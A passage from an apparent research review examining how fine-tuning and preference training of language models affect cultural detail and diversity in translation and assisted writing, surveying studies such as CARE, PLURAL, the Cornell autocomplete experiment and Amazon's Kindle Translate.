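| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | – | – |

The fine-tuned models matched individual respondents better on average, which is the usual aim of such training. They did so largely by giving the most common answer regardless of which respondent they were simulating. As a group, respondents chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models chose little more than one. Sometimes the models favored an unpopular option. When asked how often they attend religious services, one version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of respondents had chosen.

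This training involved no preference judgments, so a model can become less culturally diverse without them. American data wasn't the cause, since leaving out the American and Australian respondents lowered diversity further in four of the six models. The result is therefore a narrowing of diversity, not a pull toward a default culture. However, the models had already been through instruction training, and all six were less diverse than people before the experiment began. Without results from their base models, we can't tell how much of that initial gap came from preference training.

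This does not necessarily contradict Skobelev and colleagues, whose fine-tuning on survey answers brought four models close to the human level of variety, because the two studies measured different things. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often a model repeats itself when it answers one question many times, while Zhang and colleagues compared personas from different countries. A model could do well on the first measure by mixing its answers realistically and still do badly on the second if it used nearly the same mix for every country. The amount of training and the method of choosing answers may also help explain the different results.

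Skobelev and colleagues also prove that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow. Their proof uses the chance, C, that two independent answers to the same prompt will match. If translators write "a lute" 70% of the time and "a pipa" 30% of the time, C is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that always writes "a lute" has a C of 1. The proof limits how far apart the two values can be:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √(distance of the model from people)

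The distance is the KL divergence from the people's answers to the model's. If it is 0.01, the model's C can differ from the people's by at most 0.1, so it must lie between 0.48 and 0.68. This distance shrinks as SFT improves, so with enough examples from the right people, the model's variety has to approach theirs.

Preference training offers no such guarantee, because its objective favours exaggerating whichever answers the judges prefer, and more preference data doesn't remove that effect. Better examples could therefore fix narrowing at SFT in principle, while narrowing from preference training is partly built into the method. But the guarantee for SFT applies only to the writers of the examples, so a model that perfectly imitates another model's translations will also reproduce that model's lack of variety.

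### Cultural content in the training data

Another possible cause is that the later training stages contain too little cultural material to maintain what a model learned in pretraining. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural content in 5.6 million samples from public datasets. The cultural content included customs, values and stereotypes, as well as foods, holidays and facts about particular places.

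| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| SFT for reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Cultural prompts make up a larger share of the preference data than of the SFT data overall, although Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in cultural content across the stages, including from SFT to preference data. The share does fall within several subjects, such as the humanities and arts, where it drops from 49% to 36%. The overall share is still higher because maths problems, which rarely mention culture, make up about 42% of the labelled SFT data and only 4% of the preference data.

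The percentages correspond to about 182,000 cultural prompts in the labelled SFT data and 11,000 in the preference data, so the SFT data still has far more of them.

The fall from 65% to 12% probably overstates the change after pretraining. The researchers labelled entire documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets. A long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is, and a prompt with no cultural content can still get an answer that has some. They also gave smaller languages more weight in the pretraining sample than they have on the web.

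The labels are uncertain. Agreement between the labelling model and the majority of human annotators on the type of cultural content ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators also disagreed considerably with one another. The difference between 12% and 18% is therefore weak evidence, but the reasoning dataset's 0.8% is so low that labelling errors are unlikely to explain it.

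Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 24% of the prompts that users had sent to chatbots and later shared with researchers. The share was somewhat lower in the preference dataset. In the SFT dataset it was half that of users' prompts, and in the reasoning dataset it was almost zero. Datasets for later training can also have high shares, such as 50% for PRISM and 68% for Aya, an SFT dataset written by volunteers in many countries.

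A cultural prompt doesn't necessarily teach a model to preserve culture. One prompt labelled as cultural is a request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. Whether the model learns to keep or replace the king depends on the answer, and the researchers didn't label answers. Their figures therefore show how often each stage gives a model the opportunity to learn about culture, but not what it learns.

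If the Starling result holds more widely, a shortage of cultural material could limit both the harm and the benefit of preference training. This may not hold if the model learns to use simple wording from other prompts and then does the same when writing about the pipa.

### Translation before and after the later stages

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot come closer to the ideal comparison because they tested a translation model before and after its later training. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), they measured how literally people and models translated English texts, including news, social media posts, speech and literature, into 54 languages and regional varieties.

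Their literalness index runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more literal. It combines six automatic measures. Some compare the meanings of words or whole passages, while others measure how many words have a direct counterpart or how closely the grammar matches. The researchers gave more weight to the measures that best separated literal translations of English idioms from natural ones. For example, a literal French translation of "I have other fish to fry" still mentions fish.

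| Translator | Literalness |
|---|---|
| People | 0.582 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0.594 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, finished version | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, after SFT | 0.610 |
| NLLB 600M, an older translation program | 0.619 |

The later stages made a small difference, moving Olmo about a quarter of the way from its SFT score to the human score. Switching NLLB from searching for a highly probable translation to drawing words at random according to their probabilities lowered its score by about four times as much, though it also made the translations far worse.

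Olmo is also a weak translator. Marmonier and colleagues analysed only translations that passed an automatic quality check, and fewer than a third of Olmo's did. The set of sentences that passed wasn't exactly the same for both versions, which could explain part of the small difference between them. The finished version's translations were slightly worse on average than the SFT version's, which makes it harder to call the freer wording an improvement.

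The comparison can't show that preference training made Olmo less literal, because the later training included both DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Also testing the version that Olmo's developers released between those two stages would narrow down the cause.

Editing gave a different result. When Marmonier and colleagues asked the models to improve human translations, the finished Olmo made 49% of the passages it changed more literal and 43% less literal. The SFT version made 42% more literal and 50% less literal. Yet the edited translations from the two versions had almost the same average literalness, at 0.592. The later training seems to have made Olmo edit toward the source more often, with little effect on average literalness.

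Both versions of Olmo rewrote about 98% of the human translations. Both were slightly more likely to change a free translation than a literal one, while human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal one. The correlations are tiny but nearly identical for the two versions, so the later training didn't create this tendency. A model may replace a translator's inventive translation of an English joke whether or not the model has had preference training.

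A lower literalness score doesn't show whether the image survived, as with the saying about Cao Cao. The usual French equivalent of having "fish to fry" replaces the fish with cats to be whipped, but a free rewording that kept the fish would also lower the score. All the source texts were in English, so the results can't show how the later training affects translations from less dominant languages.

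### Training translators on preferences

In an early experiment applying preference training directly to translation, researchers first taught the small model LLaMA-7B basic translation through supervised fine-tuning. They then trained a reward model on preferences for faithfulness, expressiveness and elegance, the traditional Chinese standards for a good translation, and used reinforcement learning to raise LLaMA-7B's scores.

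One of the test sentences comes from *The Great Gatsby*, whose narrator belongs to a family of "prominent, well-to-do people" that has lived in the same Midwestern city for three generations. The table gives approximate English versions of the model's Chinese translations.

| Stage | What the Chinese says |
|---|---|
| SFT | My family has been in this midwestern city for three generations. |
| 500 steps of preference training | My family has been in this midwestern city for three generations, all respected and wealthy people. |
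| 1,000 steps | For three generations my house, in a city of Zhongzhou between the centre and the west, has been of upper-middling rank. |

Preference training first restored a detail that the SFT version had left out. By 1,000 steps, however, the narrator was using classical Chinese pronouns and sentence endings, like a scholar of an earlier dynasty describing Minnesota, and the family's prominence had faded again. Zhongzhou is an old name for China's central plains, although the characters can also mean "central state".

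The same training pushed the model's English toward an older style. The SFT version's translation of a famous eighth-century poem by Li Bai was plain and clumsy, with a speaker "looking down at the homeland". After 1,000 training steps, the speaker would "bend mine eyes to think of home". An intermediate version added a sigh that isn't in the Chinese, which the developers praised as a personal touch and Berman would probably have called ennoblement.

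These results show domestication, but toward old literary styles instead of the plain modern prose that many critics expect from language models. They fit the prediction that the direction depends on what the judges or reward model rate highly. However, the developers selected the few examples available and didn't report how often such changes occurred. A firmer test would be to train the same SFT model with two rewards, one for elegance and one for keeping the source's images, and compare the translations.

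*Better Literary Translation* describes a larger and more recent experiment in English-to-Chinese translation, which used sentences with metaphors and similes from about 400 literary works. One AI translator revised drafts to make the Chinese more natural, a second revised them to preserve figurative language and tone, and a third combined their versions. An AI evaluator scored the results for fluency and literary effect. The researchers used the best translations for supervised fine-tuning and the differences in score to build about 180,000 preference pairs.

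They then compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B on this material. The method that worked best was to train a reward model on the pairs and use it in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several translations of each sentence and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the final translations out of 100.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 65.7 |
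| SFT, then DPO | 63.4 |
| SFT, then a reward model with GRPO | 67.3 |

This judge rated the translations worse after DPO and better after GRPO, even though both methods used the same preferences. Two related methods that also learn directly from the pairs did about as badly as DPO. Researchers who compare a model before and after training with only one method could therefore mistake a weakness of that method for an effect of the preferences.

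The GRPO reward also included a small bonus for using the same words as the AI-written reference translation. This could discourage equally good alternatives, but the main results include no measure of how varied the translations were. They also include no separate score for culture-specific items. The evaluator rewarded both fluency and literary effect, which can conflict, since a familiar Chinese idiom might be more fluent but keeping the English image might have more literary effect. The test sentences all contain figures of speech, so counting the English images kept in the SFT and GRPO versions would show whether GRPO made the model more or less likely to keep them.

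The change in SFT data improved the model more than preference training did. Replacing the original reference translations with the AI-refined ones for SFT raised the score by 8.65 points, while adding GRPO raised it by 1.51. The model would have picked up any cultural habits in the refined translations during SFT, before preference training began.

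## Studies of people and institutions that use the tools

A model's changes to cultural details reach readers only if the people using it leave them in the text. If a model replaces a pipa with a banjo, a writer can change it back, and a publisher can pay someone to check for such substitutions. In experiments, writers keep much of what a model suggests. There is far less evidence about how much of a model's output remains in the translations that companies sell.

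### Indians and Americans writing with autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, run at Cornell University with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, plus an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key. The others wrote without suggestions.

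The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food, always Christmas for the festival, and almost always a Western celebrity for the public figure. This is default-culture pull, because the model's instructions gave the topic but not the writer's country. Its suggestions became more Indian once the preceding text included some Indian context.

Participants mostly kept typing instead of accepting these first suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who had suggestions. Sushi appeared in none of the essays written alone and in three of those written with suggestions. An Indian public figure was the choice of 54% of the Indians who wrote alone and 44% of those who had suggestions. With so few people, any of these differences could be due to chance.

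Accepted suggestions from the model made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. To test whether the suggestions made the essays more alike, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared every pair on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. The table gives the effect of suggestions as Cohen's d.

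| Essays compared | Increase in similarity (d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, both using suggestions | 0.44 |
| Indians using suggestions with Americans writing alone | 0.22 |
| Americans using suggestions with Indians writing alone | 0.12 |

The first two rows show a similar amount of narrowing within each country. The last two are the evidence that Indians moved toward American writing more than Americans moved toward Indian writing. Both effects are small, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Their tests also treat thousands of pairs as independent although all come from 118 people, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

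These similarity scores can also reflect the length of texts instead of their content. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) showed that length explained most of an earlier finding about political discussions on Reddit. Length probably doesn't explain the Cornell result, because the essays were of similar length and the embeddings came from a commercial service. Liu and Shu rated none of the one-off comparisons that used commercial embeddings as at risk of this error. They also used three different sets of embeddings to recheck a well-known experiment in which writers received story ideas from an AI, and in all three the stories were still more alike.

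Agarwal and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy was 91% on essays written without suggestions and 84% on those written with them. For the leave e-mails, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%; always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. The e-mails mention no festivals or dishes, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. But the model's most common phrases for this task included "finds you well", which is stock office English in many countries. The e-mail result may therefore reflect a loss of variety more than a shift toward specifically American manners.

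The essays show what can go missing. One participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, described sweets, new clothes, gifts and family gatherings. An unaided essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". The assisted essays kept some specific details, since the first mentioned lighting diyas (small oil lamps) and the second named Hyderabadi biryani. The essays are by different people, and the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they can't show how often such details disappeared.

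The paper's other main claim, that Americans gained more efficiency, is weaker. Suggestions cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans, and the savings did not differ significantly. The claim depends on a different measure, which divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Americans wrote faster even without help and accepted fewer suggestions, so they would score higher on this measure even if each suggestion saved everyone the same amount of time.

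The experiment used one model, now well out of date, and very short texts. Its Indian participants worked on an English-language site and may know American culture better than most Indians do. They also wrote from scratch, so there was no source text to preserve.

The study didn't test a version of GPT-4o from before preference training either, so it can't show which stage of training led the model to suggest Christmas. English text online probably mentions Christmas far more often than Diwali, so a base model might suggest it as often as GPT-4o did. This would be unusually easy to test because base models are trained to continue text. Researchers could repeat the experiment with suggestions from each training stage of an open model such as Olmo 3.

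### Follow-ups with essays and e-mails

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Cornell design for 149 new participants. Indians again took more of their text from the model than Americans did (44% against 18%). Because every participant received suggestions, the study couldn't retest whether suggestions make Indian and American essays more alike.

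The study tested whether a warning helps. Before they began, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about values. They took 24% of their text from the model, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. In two other versions, participants first answered the same questions about themselves. Compared with people who saw no chart, they did not rely on the model significantly less, and their essays were slightly more alike. A warning may help, but the effect seems to depend on apparently minor details.

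A study of office e-mail shows that AI drafts can influence people's writing style in either direction. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) analysed e-mails that 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote in their own languages to an imagined supervisor. Each person wrote one e-mail alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. The table shows the average change from the e-mail each person wrote alone.

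| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| Americans | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Drafts in the other culture's style changed people's e-mails far more than drafts in their own. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive, but much of the difference arises because people edited the drafts so little, which is the more important finding. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the average final e-mail came from the draft, so the e-mails ended up close to whatever draft people were given and changed more when that draft was further from their own style. Even Japanese employees, for whom a blunt message to a superior can be risky, kept most of a direct draft, although slightly less than they kept of the indirect one.

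These figures exclude people who chose not to use the drafts. About a third of the Americans skipped at least one draft, some because they wanted to sound like themselves, while nearly all the Japanese participants used both. Participants may have been less careful because they never sent the e-mails.

Sakai and colleagues picked the most direct and most indirect drafts that three models had produced, so the experiment doesn't show what a Japanese user would normally get. Their full set of 54 drafts gives some idea of that. Drafts written from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 signs of indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for drafts from English prompts, so the models adjusted somewhat to the language of the prompt.

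Professional writers describe similar defaults in stories. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling tool, one writer deliberately left out any clues about the characters' background and got people who "were white and middle class". Another kept getting a white man in his forties. These are individual recollections from writing sessions, without a count of how often this happened, but they match the tendency that Agarwal and colleagues recorded in the logs.

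### AI-translated books on sale

In November 2025, Amazon launched Kindle Translate, a free translation service for self-published e-book authors. By June 2026 it translated between English and Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. Amazon (2025) says in its updated announcement that thousands of authors have used the service, and customers have read millions of pages and rated the translations above four stars on average.

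No person has to read a translation before it goes on sale. Amazon evaluates each one automatically, and the author can preview it or publish it straight away. An author who can't read German will learn little from previewing a German translation. The German technology site heise pointed out in its report on the launch, *Amazon*, that the company hadn't explained who or what did the checking.

Amazon has since described its checks on a help page, *Kindle Translate Quality*. They cover mistranslations, idioms, names, additions and omissions, consistent terminology, forms of address, gender, grammar and spelling. A book with serious errors can't go on sale. Some of these checks could catch cultural losses. A check for omissions should catch a missing pipa, and one for forms of address might catch the wrong level of politeness toward a superior. But the page doesn't mention specific items being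 replaced with more general ones, so changing the pipa to "a lute" could pass. Nor does it explain whether an idiom should keep its image or get a familiar replacement, a point on which Berman's position conflicts with the cultural adaptation score of Yuan and colleagues.

Star ratings can't settle this, because they come from customers who have usually seen only the translation. Without Amazon's label, many readers wouldn't know that a machine had produced it. The Publisher's *Readers can’t spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reports that readers can't reliably identify AI literary translations. Anyone could use the label to find these books, buy a sample, and check their culture-specific items against the originals. Amazon's announcement and help page don't offer such a comparison.

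Readers also produce translations without waiting for a publisher. Haruki Murakami's new novel went on sale in Japan on 3 July 2026, and three days later someone uploaded a complete Chinese version made with AI. The Chinese news report *AI成了第一位译者？* ("Has AI become the first translator?", 紫牛新闻, 2026) found copies on sale for 1.78 yuan, about 25 US cents. No Chinese publisher had announced an edition, and a lawyer told the reporters that even sharing the file for free infringed copyright. Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026) describes a student's tool that translated the novel into Mandarin in four hours. It calls the result near-perfect, but this is a journalist's description rather than a measurement.

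Some Chinese readers welcomed the AI version because they thought human translators imposed their own style on Murakami. An editor at a publishing house told the same reporters that Murakami reads differently in Lin Shaohua's translations and in Shi Xiaowei's, and that readers have their favourites. Both views are reasonable, but if everyone read the same machine version, readers would no longer encounter the differences between Lin's Murakami and Shi's, even if the machine version were more faithful than either.

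Publishers also use AI in authorised editions. The Chinese edition of a book by the American author Neil Shubin was published in February 2026. In its preface, the translator says that AI made a rough first version and that their own role was closer to a reviser's. The publisher's editor also worked on the edition, so it had more human review than Kindle Translate requires. Even so, a reviser may keep a model's choices for the same reason that office workers kept most of their e-mail drafts.

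### What translators report

The largest recent survey of literary translators comes from CEATL, the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations, which received 1,785 responses in 2026. Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports the main results:

- More than 77% had a negative outlook on generative AI's development in translation and publishing, and 37% had considered leaving the profession.
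- About 70% had tried or used AI in connection with their work, often for research or single phrases.
- Nearly 30% reported fewer assignments and blamed AI, while around half saw no change.
- About a third had received offers to revise machine translations, and most of them declined. Nearly three-quarters of those who accepted earned less than for ordinary translation.

Offers of revision work seem to have become much more common. In an earlier survey by CEATL (2024), conducted in October 2023, only about 10% of roughly 1,500 translators had ever received such an offer. The two samples may differ, and both consist of people who chose to answer. CEATL also told translators in one survey invitation that it needed accurate data to advocate for them, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

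These surveys measure work, pay and opinions. The published results don't include the share of translators who think AI flattens an author's voice, and even a large share wouldn't show that it does. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* has the same limitation. It links overreliance on AI to harm to translators' roles, especially in tasks that need expertise, but it relies on 268 survey responses about translators and doesn't compare their translations.

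Most complaints about voice come from statements by individuals. CEATL's president, Francesca Novajra, said that translators can't accept a "good enough" approach, because translating involves interpreting an author's intentions, humour and style. The Chinese editor and translator Lei Yun wrote that AI text is fluent and almost free of grammatical errors but has no voice, rhythm or literary judgment. Spain's association of audiovisual translators, who work on subtitles and dubbing, runs a campaign called *Traducción humana*, in which twelve translators each give a reason why AI doesn't work for creative texts.

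*AI can translate words, but doesn't bear responsibility, experts say* (Lee, 2026) covers a summit in Seoul where the translator Stine An called AI a useful assistant for routine work. Another speaker, Lee Sang-bin, argued that the real problem is responsibility, since AI can't answer for its choices of tone, rhythm and cultural framing, an objection that would apply even if the translations were excellent.

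Professional translators know their field well, so their complaints are a good guide to what researchers should measure. But they also compete with the tools for work, and they may notice small faults that most readers would miss.

In one anecdote, contrary to the usual complaint, human translators removed a culture-specific detail that ChatGPT kept. The blog languagehat (2025), in *More on AI Translation*, quotes Victoria Livingstone, who once helped translate an American television notice that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. A colleague from Mexico City thought a literal Spanish version would sound bizarre because the toy isn't iconic there, so they changed it to "toys". When Livingstone later gave ChatGPT the line, it kept the ducks. The notice also showed thousands of yellow ducks on screen, which is another reason to keep them. Livingstone suspects that AI translation will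 flatten style and nuance, and may still be right that the literal version was uninspired. But "flattened" can mean dull wording as well as lost cultural detail, and a survey that used the word without explaining it would mix the two.

### The case for access

The best argument for these tools is that most books are never translated. Amazon says that fewer than 5% of the titles on its American site have been available in more than one language. According to Publishers Weekly, a 2022 Authors Guild survey found that literary translators earned an average of 13 cents a word. At that rate, an 80,000-word novel costs $10,400 to translate. Livingstone mentions a British company, GlobeScribe, that offers to translate a novel with AI for $100. Kindle Translate is free for authors. One author told Amazon that the service let them offer their work in languages they could not otherwise have afforded.

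When nobody would have paid to translate a self-published novel, the choice is between a flawed translation and no translation. A Portuguese reader who gets "a lute" in place of "a pipa" loses something, but much less than a reader who never gets the book. Amazon hasn't said how many Kindle Translate books would otherwise have gone untranslated, but the share is probably high for self-published work.

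The argument is weaker for a book that would have had a human translator anyway. Murakami's previous novel appeared in China through an ordinary publisher 18 months after its Japanese release. An AI version of the new one gives readers earlier access, but if it also makes an official edition less profitable, they could end up with only the AI version. The argument is also weaker when a publisher replaces a translator with a cheaper reviser on a book it had already decided to publish. The translators' reports of lost assignments suggest that some replacement is already happening, although they can't be sure why a publisher stopped offering them work.

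Independent and nonprofit presses published 86% of translated works, according to a 2019 analysis cited by Publishers Weekly. These presses have the least money, so cheaper translation could let them publish books they now turn down, or could tempt them to stop paying human translators for the kinds of books they already publish.

Access also depends on which languages a service covers. Every Kindle Translate pairing is between English and another major European language. A novelist who writes in Spanish can use it to reach American readers, but one who writes in Tamil or Swahili can't use it.

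## Attempts to keep cultural detail

Developers can try to keep more cultural detail by changing the preferences they train models on, and users can try changing their instructions or how they revise a text. Each attempt also tests a possible cause. If the same training method has the opposite effect with different preferences, the data is the main cause. If an already trained model keeps the pipa once the prompt explains what a pipa is, lack of knowledge was at least part of the problem.

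### Preferences from native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) builds a dataset from 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture. The researchers then trained four small models on pairs of the best and worst answers to each question, using DPO and two similar methods, KTO and SimPO.

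The table shows two models' average scores on new questions. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a human reference answer, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. The general preferences come from a translated English dataset.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | Gemma 2 9B, Arabic | Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.49 | 3.78 | 5.33 | 3.30 |
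| SFT on CARE | 6.44 | 3.81 | 5.46 | 3.44 |
| DPO on general preferences | 6.38 | 4.16 | 5.77 | 3.88 |
| DPO on CARE | 6.90 | 4.89 | 5.85 | 3.87 |

In Chinese, DPO on general preferences made Gemma slightly worse, while DPO on native speakers' preferences from CARE made it better, so the choice of data matters. KTO and SimPO also raised both models' Chinese and Arabic scores. In Arabic, however, general preferences did almost as well as CARE, perhaps because the general dataset had about three times as many Arabic examples.

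The two datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as in their judges. Some of the answers in CARE came from much larger models, including GPT-4o, so the small models may have learned facts from those answers rather than the native speakers' preferences. To separate these effects, researchers could have people from another country rank the same answers and then repeat the training.

Preference training also did little for a model that lacked knowledge of a culture. Llama scored 2.63 on Japanese culture, and DPO on CARE raised this to 3.11. A version with extra pretraining and instruction training in Japanese scored 5.69 before CARE training and 6.01 after. The main problem for Japanese therefore seems to have been missing knowledge, which better judges can't supply.

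A model can also know about a culture without being able to explain it to outsiders. Guo and colleagues note that models often wrongly describe *laowai*, a usually neutral Chinese word for a foreigner, as disrespectful. A model that learns the right meaning can answer a Chinese user's question, but to translate a novel into English, it also has to choose between "foreigner", which is easy to read, and "laowai", which needs an explanation. CARE has no tasks like this, and its judges belonged to the culture in question and read answers in their own language, so it didn't test whether an outsider would understand.

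The training would probably suit someone adapting an American text for Japanese readers, since that user needs a model that knows Japanese manners. It could even increase domestication, because it rewards whatever sounds right to the audience. The researchers also left out contested topics, such as the niqab, so the results don't show what happens when people within one culture disagree.

### Preferences built from surveys

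In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from an international values survey instead of ratings. They used language models to turn the responses of 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries, into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In one dilemma, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred reply advises against it.

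The researchers used DPO to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used 900 other dilemmas to score each copy on nine scales, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy, then compared those scores with the country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of managers in 62 societies.

Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. Training on Community Alignment, the five-country preference dataset, helped moderately for India but not for Brazil, even though it supplied more examples than PLURAL.

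Indian dilemmas based on real survey responses reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for those the researchers generated from invented personas. Both sets used the same procedure and the same number of examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data source fairly well.

People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged which replies were more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's replies over the original model's 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone could be due to chance. The dilemmas all came from the 36 on which the two models differed most, so the difference in everyday use is probably smaller.

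Agarwal and colleagues also argue that post-training can erase each country's distinctive traits. The real countries' profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, while those of the five trained copies were 0.089 apart, or 18% of that distance. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same preferred replies, the copies were 23% as far apart as the real countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

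All five copies began as the same model, with no distance between them, so these figures don't show that DPO erased anything. DPO created only 18% of the real differences between countries. The gap between DPO and SFT is also smaller than it looks, because DPO was measured after a single pass, when SFT had reached only 23%. The earlier experiment on survey answers is stronger evidence of flattening, because fine-tuning there reduced differences that the models had already shown.

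None of these tests involved adapting a text. When adapting one, a model trained on Indian survey responses might make a daughter more obedient to suit the new setting, as in the earlier example. The same model could be useful to someone localising an advice column if they wanted the advice itself to change.

### Training for agreement between languages

A model may give different answers to the same person in different languages. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) give the example of a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. To fix this without human judges, they ask a model the same multiple-choice question in eight languages, take the most common answer as the preferred one, and train the model with DPO to give that answer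 in all eight.

They measure agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much pairs of languages agree beyond what chance would produce. If pairs gave the same answer 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 40%, κ would be 0.5. Invalid answers count as disagreements. Training raised κ from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B.

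Whether this preserves a culture depends on the question. The researchers removed references to countries from the training questions, so several answers could be right. Suppose the question is what people eat for breakfast, with the options bread, rice, porridge and soup. If the model answers "bread" in three languages and no other option gets more than two, "bread" becomes the preferred answer in all eight languages. Training then treats "rice" as a mistake in Indonesian, where it may have been the better answer.

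The answers chosen as targets favoured the United States by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the models' original answers did. This lean didn't carry over to the trained models, where no country's share moved by more than 1.2 points. But Llama's accuracy on questions about particular countries fell from 69.8% to 62.0% for countries the training covered and from 62.2% to 56.7% for others. Llama also became worse at answering as a person from a stated country. The other two models lost much less, and a softer version of the consensus rule recovered most of Llama's losses.

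Resck and colleagues warn that such training could suppress legitimate cultural variation, and recommend it only where the user's culture is explicit. Someone who wants a text adapted separately for eight audiences would consider agreement between the versions a fault.

Translation could use a different kind of agreement, based on the source text rather than a vote. If a Chinese story has a pipa in it, its translations into eight languages should normally have one too. Preference pairs could reward keeping such details in every language, but the researchers didn't test translation.

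### Briefs that state purpose and audience

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can tell it what a translation is for. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) traces this idea to Christiane Nord's translation brief, a set of instructions about purpose, audience and conditions. Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni give a full example in *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*. Their prompt describes promotional text for an Italian department store's website, addressed to a general audience, and specifies a "persuasive, elegant, and natural style". It doesn't specify what to keep from the Italian, so a model could follow the brief perfectly and still drop an Italian custom.

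Translation briefs can improve quality. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. Two professional translators scored the results out of 10, deducting points for each error. Translations made with a brief averaged 8.66, while those made with a plain request averaged 7.84, a difference equal to about eight minor errors. The brief mostly reduced awkward phrasing. Automatic measures gave higher scores to the plain-request translations, probably because they compared every translation with a single human version.

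Earlier results were mixed. According to Lai and Li, Masaru Yamada found in 2023 that stating the purpose and audience made ChatGPT's translations more domesticated, while Sui He found in 2024 that a basic prompt did better than one containing a translation brief.

The largest test, *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, covered more than 50 languages. In its detailed study of five languages, instructions raised the larger models' scores for suiting the purpose by about 10 points out of 100, and their scores for preserving meaning by 2.6. For example, an instruction to write a sarcastic message between friends changed a stiff French sentence with the formal *vous* into a casual one with *tu*. Gains were largest in conversation and social media, and close to zero in news.

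Part of the gain comes from the study's design, because the judge also scored the plain translations against instructions that the model had never seen. The score is also weak evidence about cultural detail, since a translation could match the requested tone perfectly and still lose that detail, for example by calling a more specific instrument a lute.

Instructions sometimes made the smallest model perform worse. Its rate of serious failures in Javanese rose from 7% to 45.5%, often because it wrote in Indonesian instead. As with the Bangladeshi currency in maths problems for Indian children, the output suited a larger neighbouring group instead of the intended audience.

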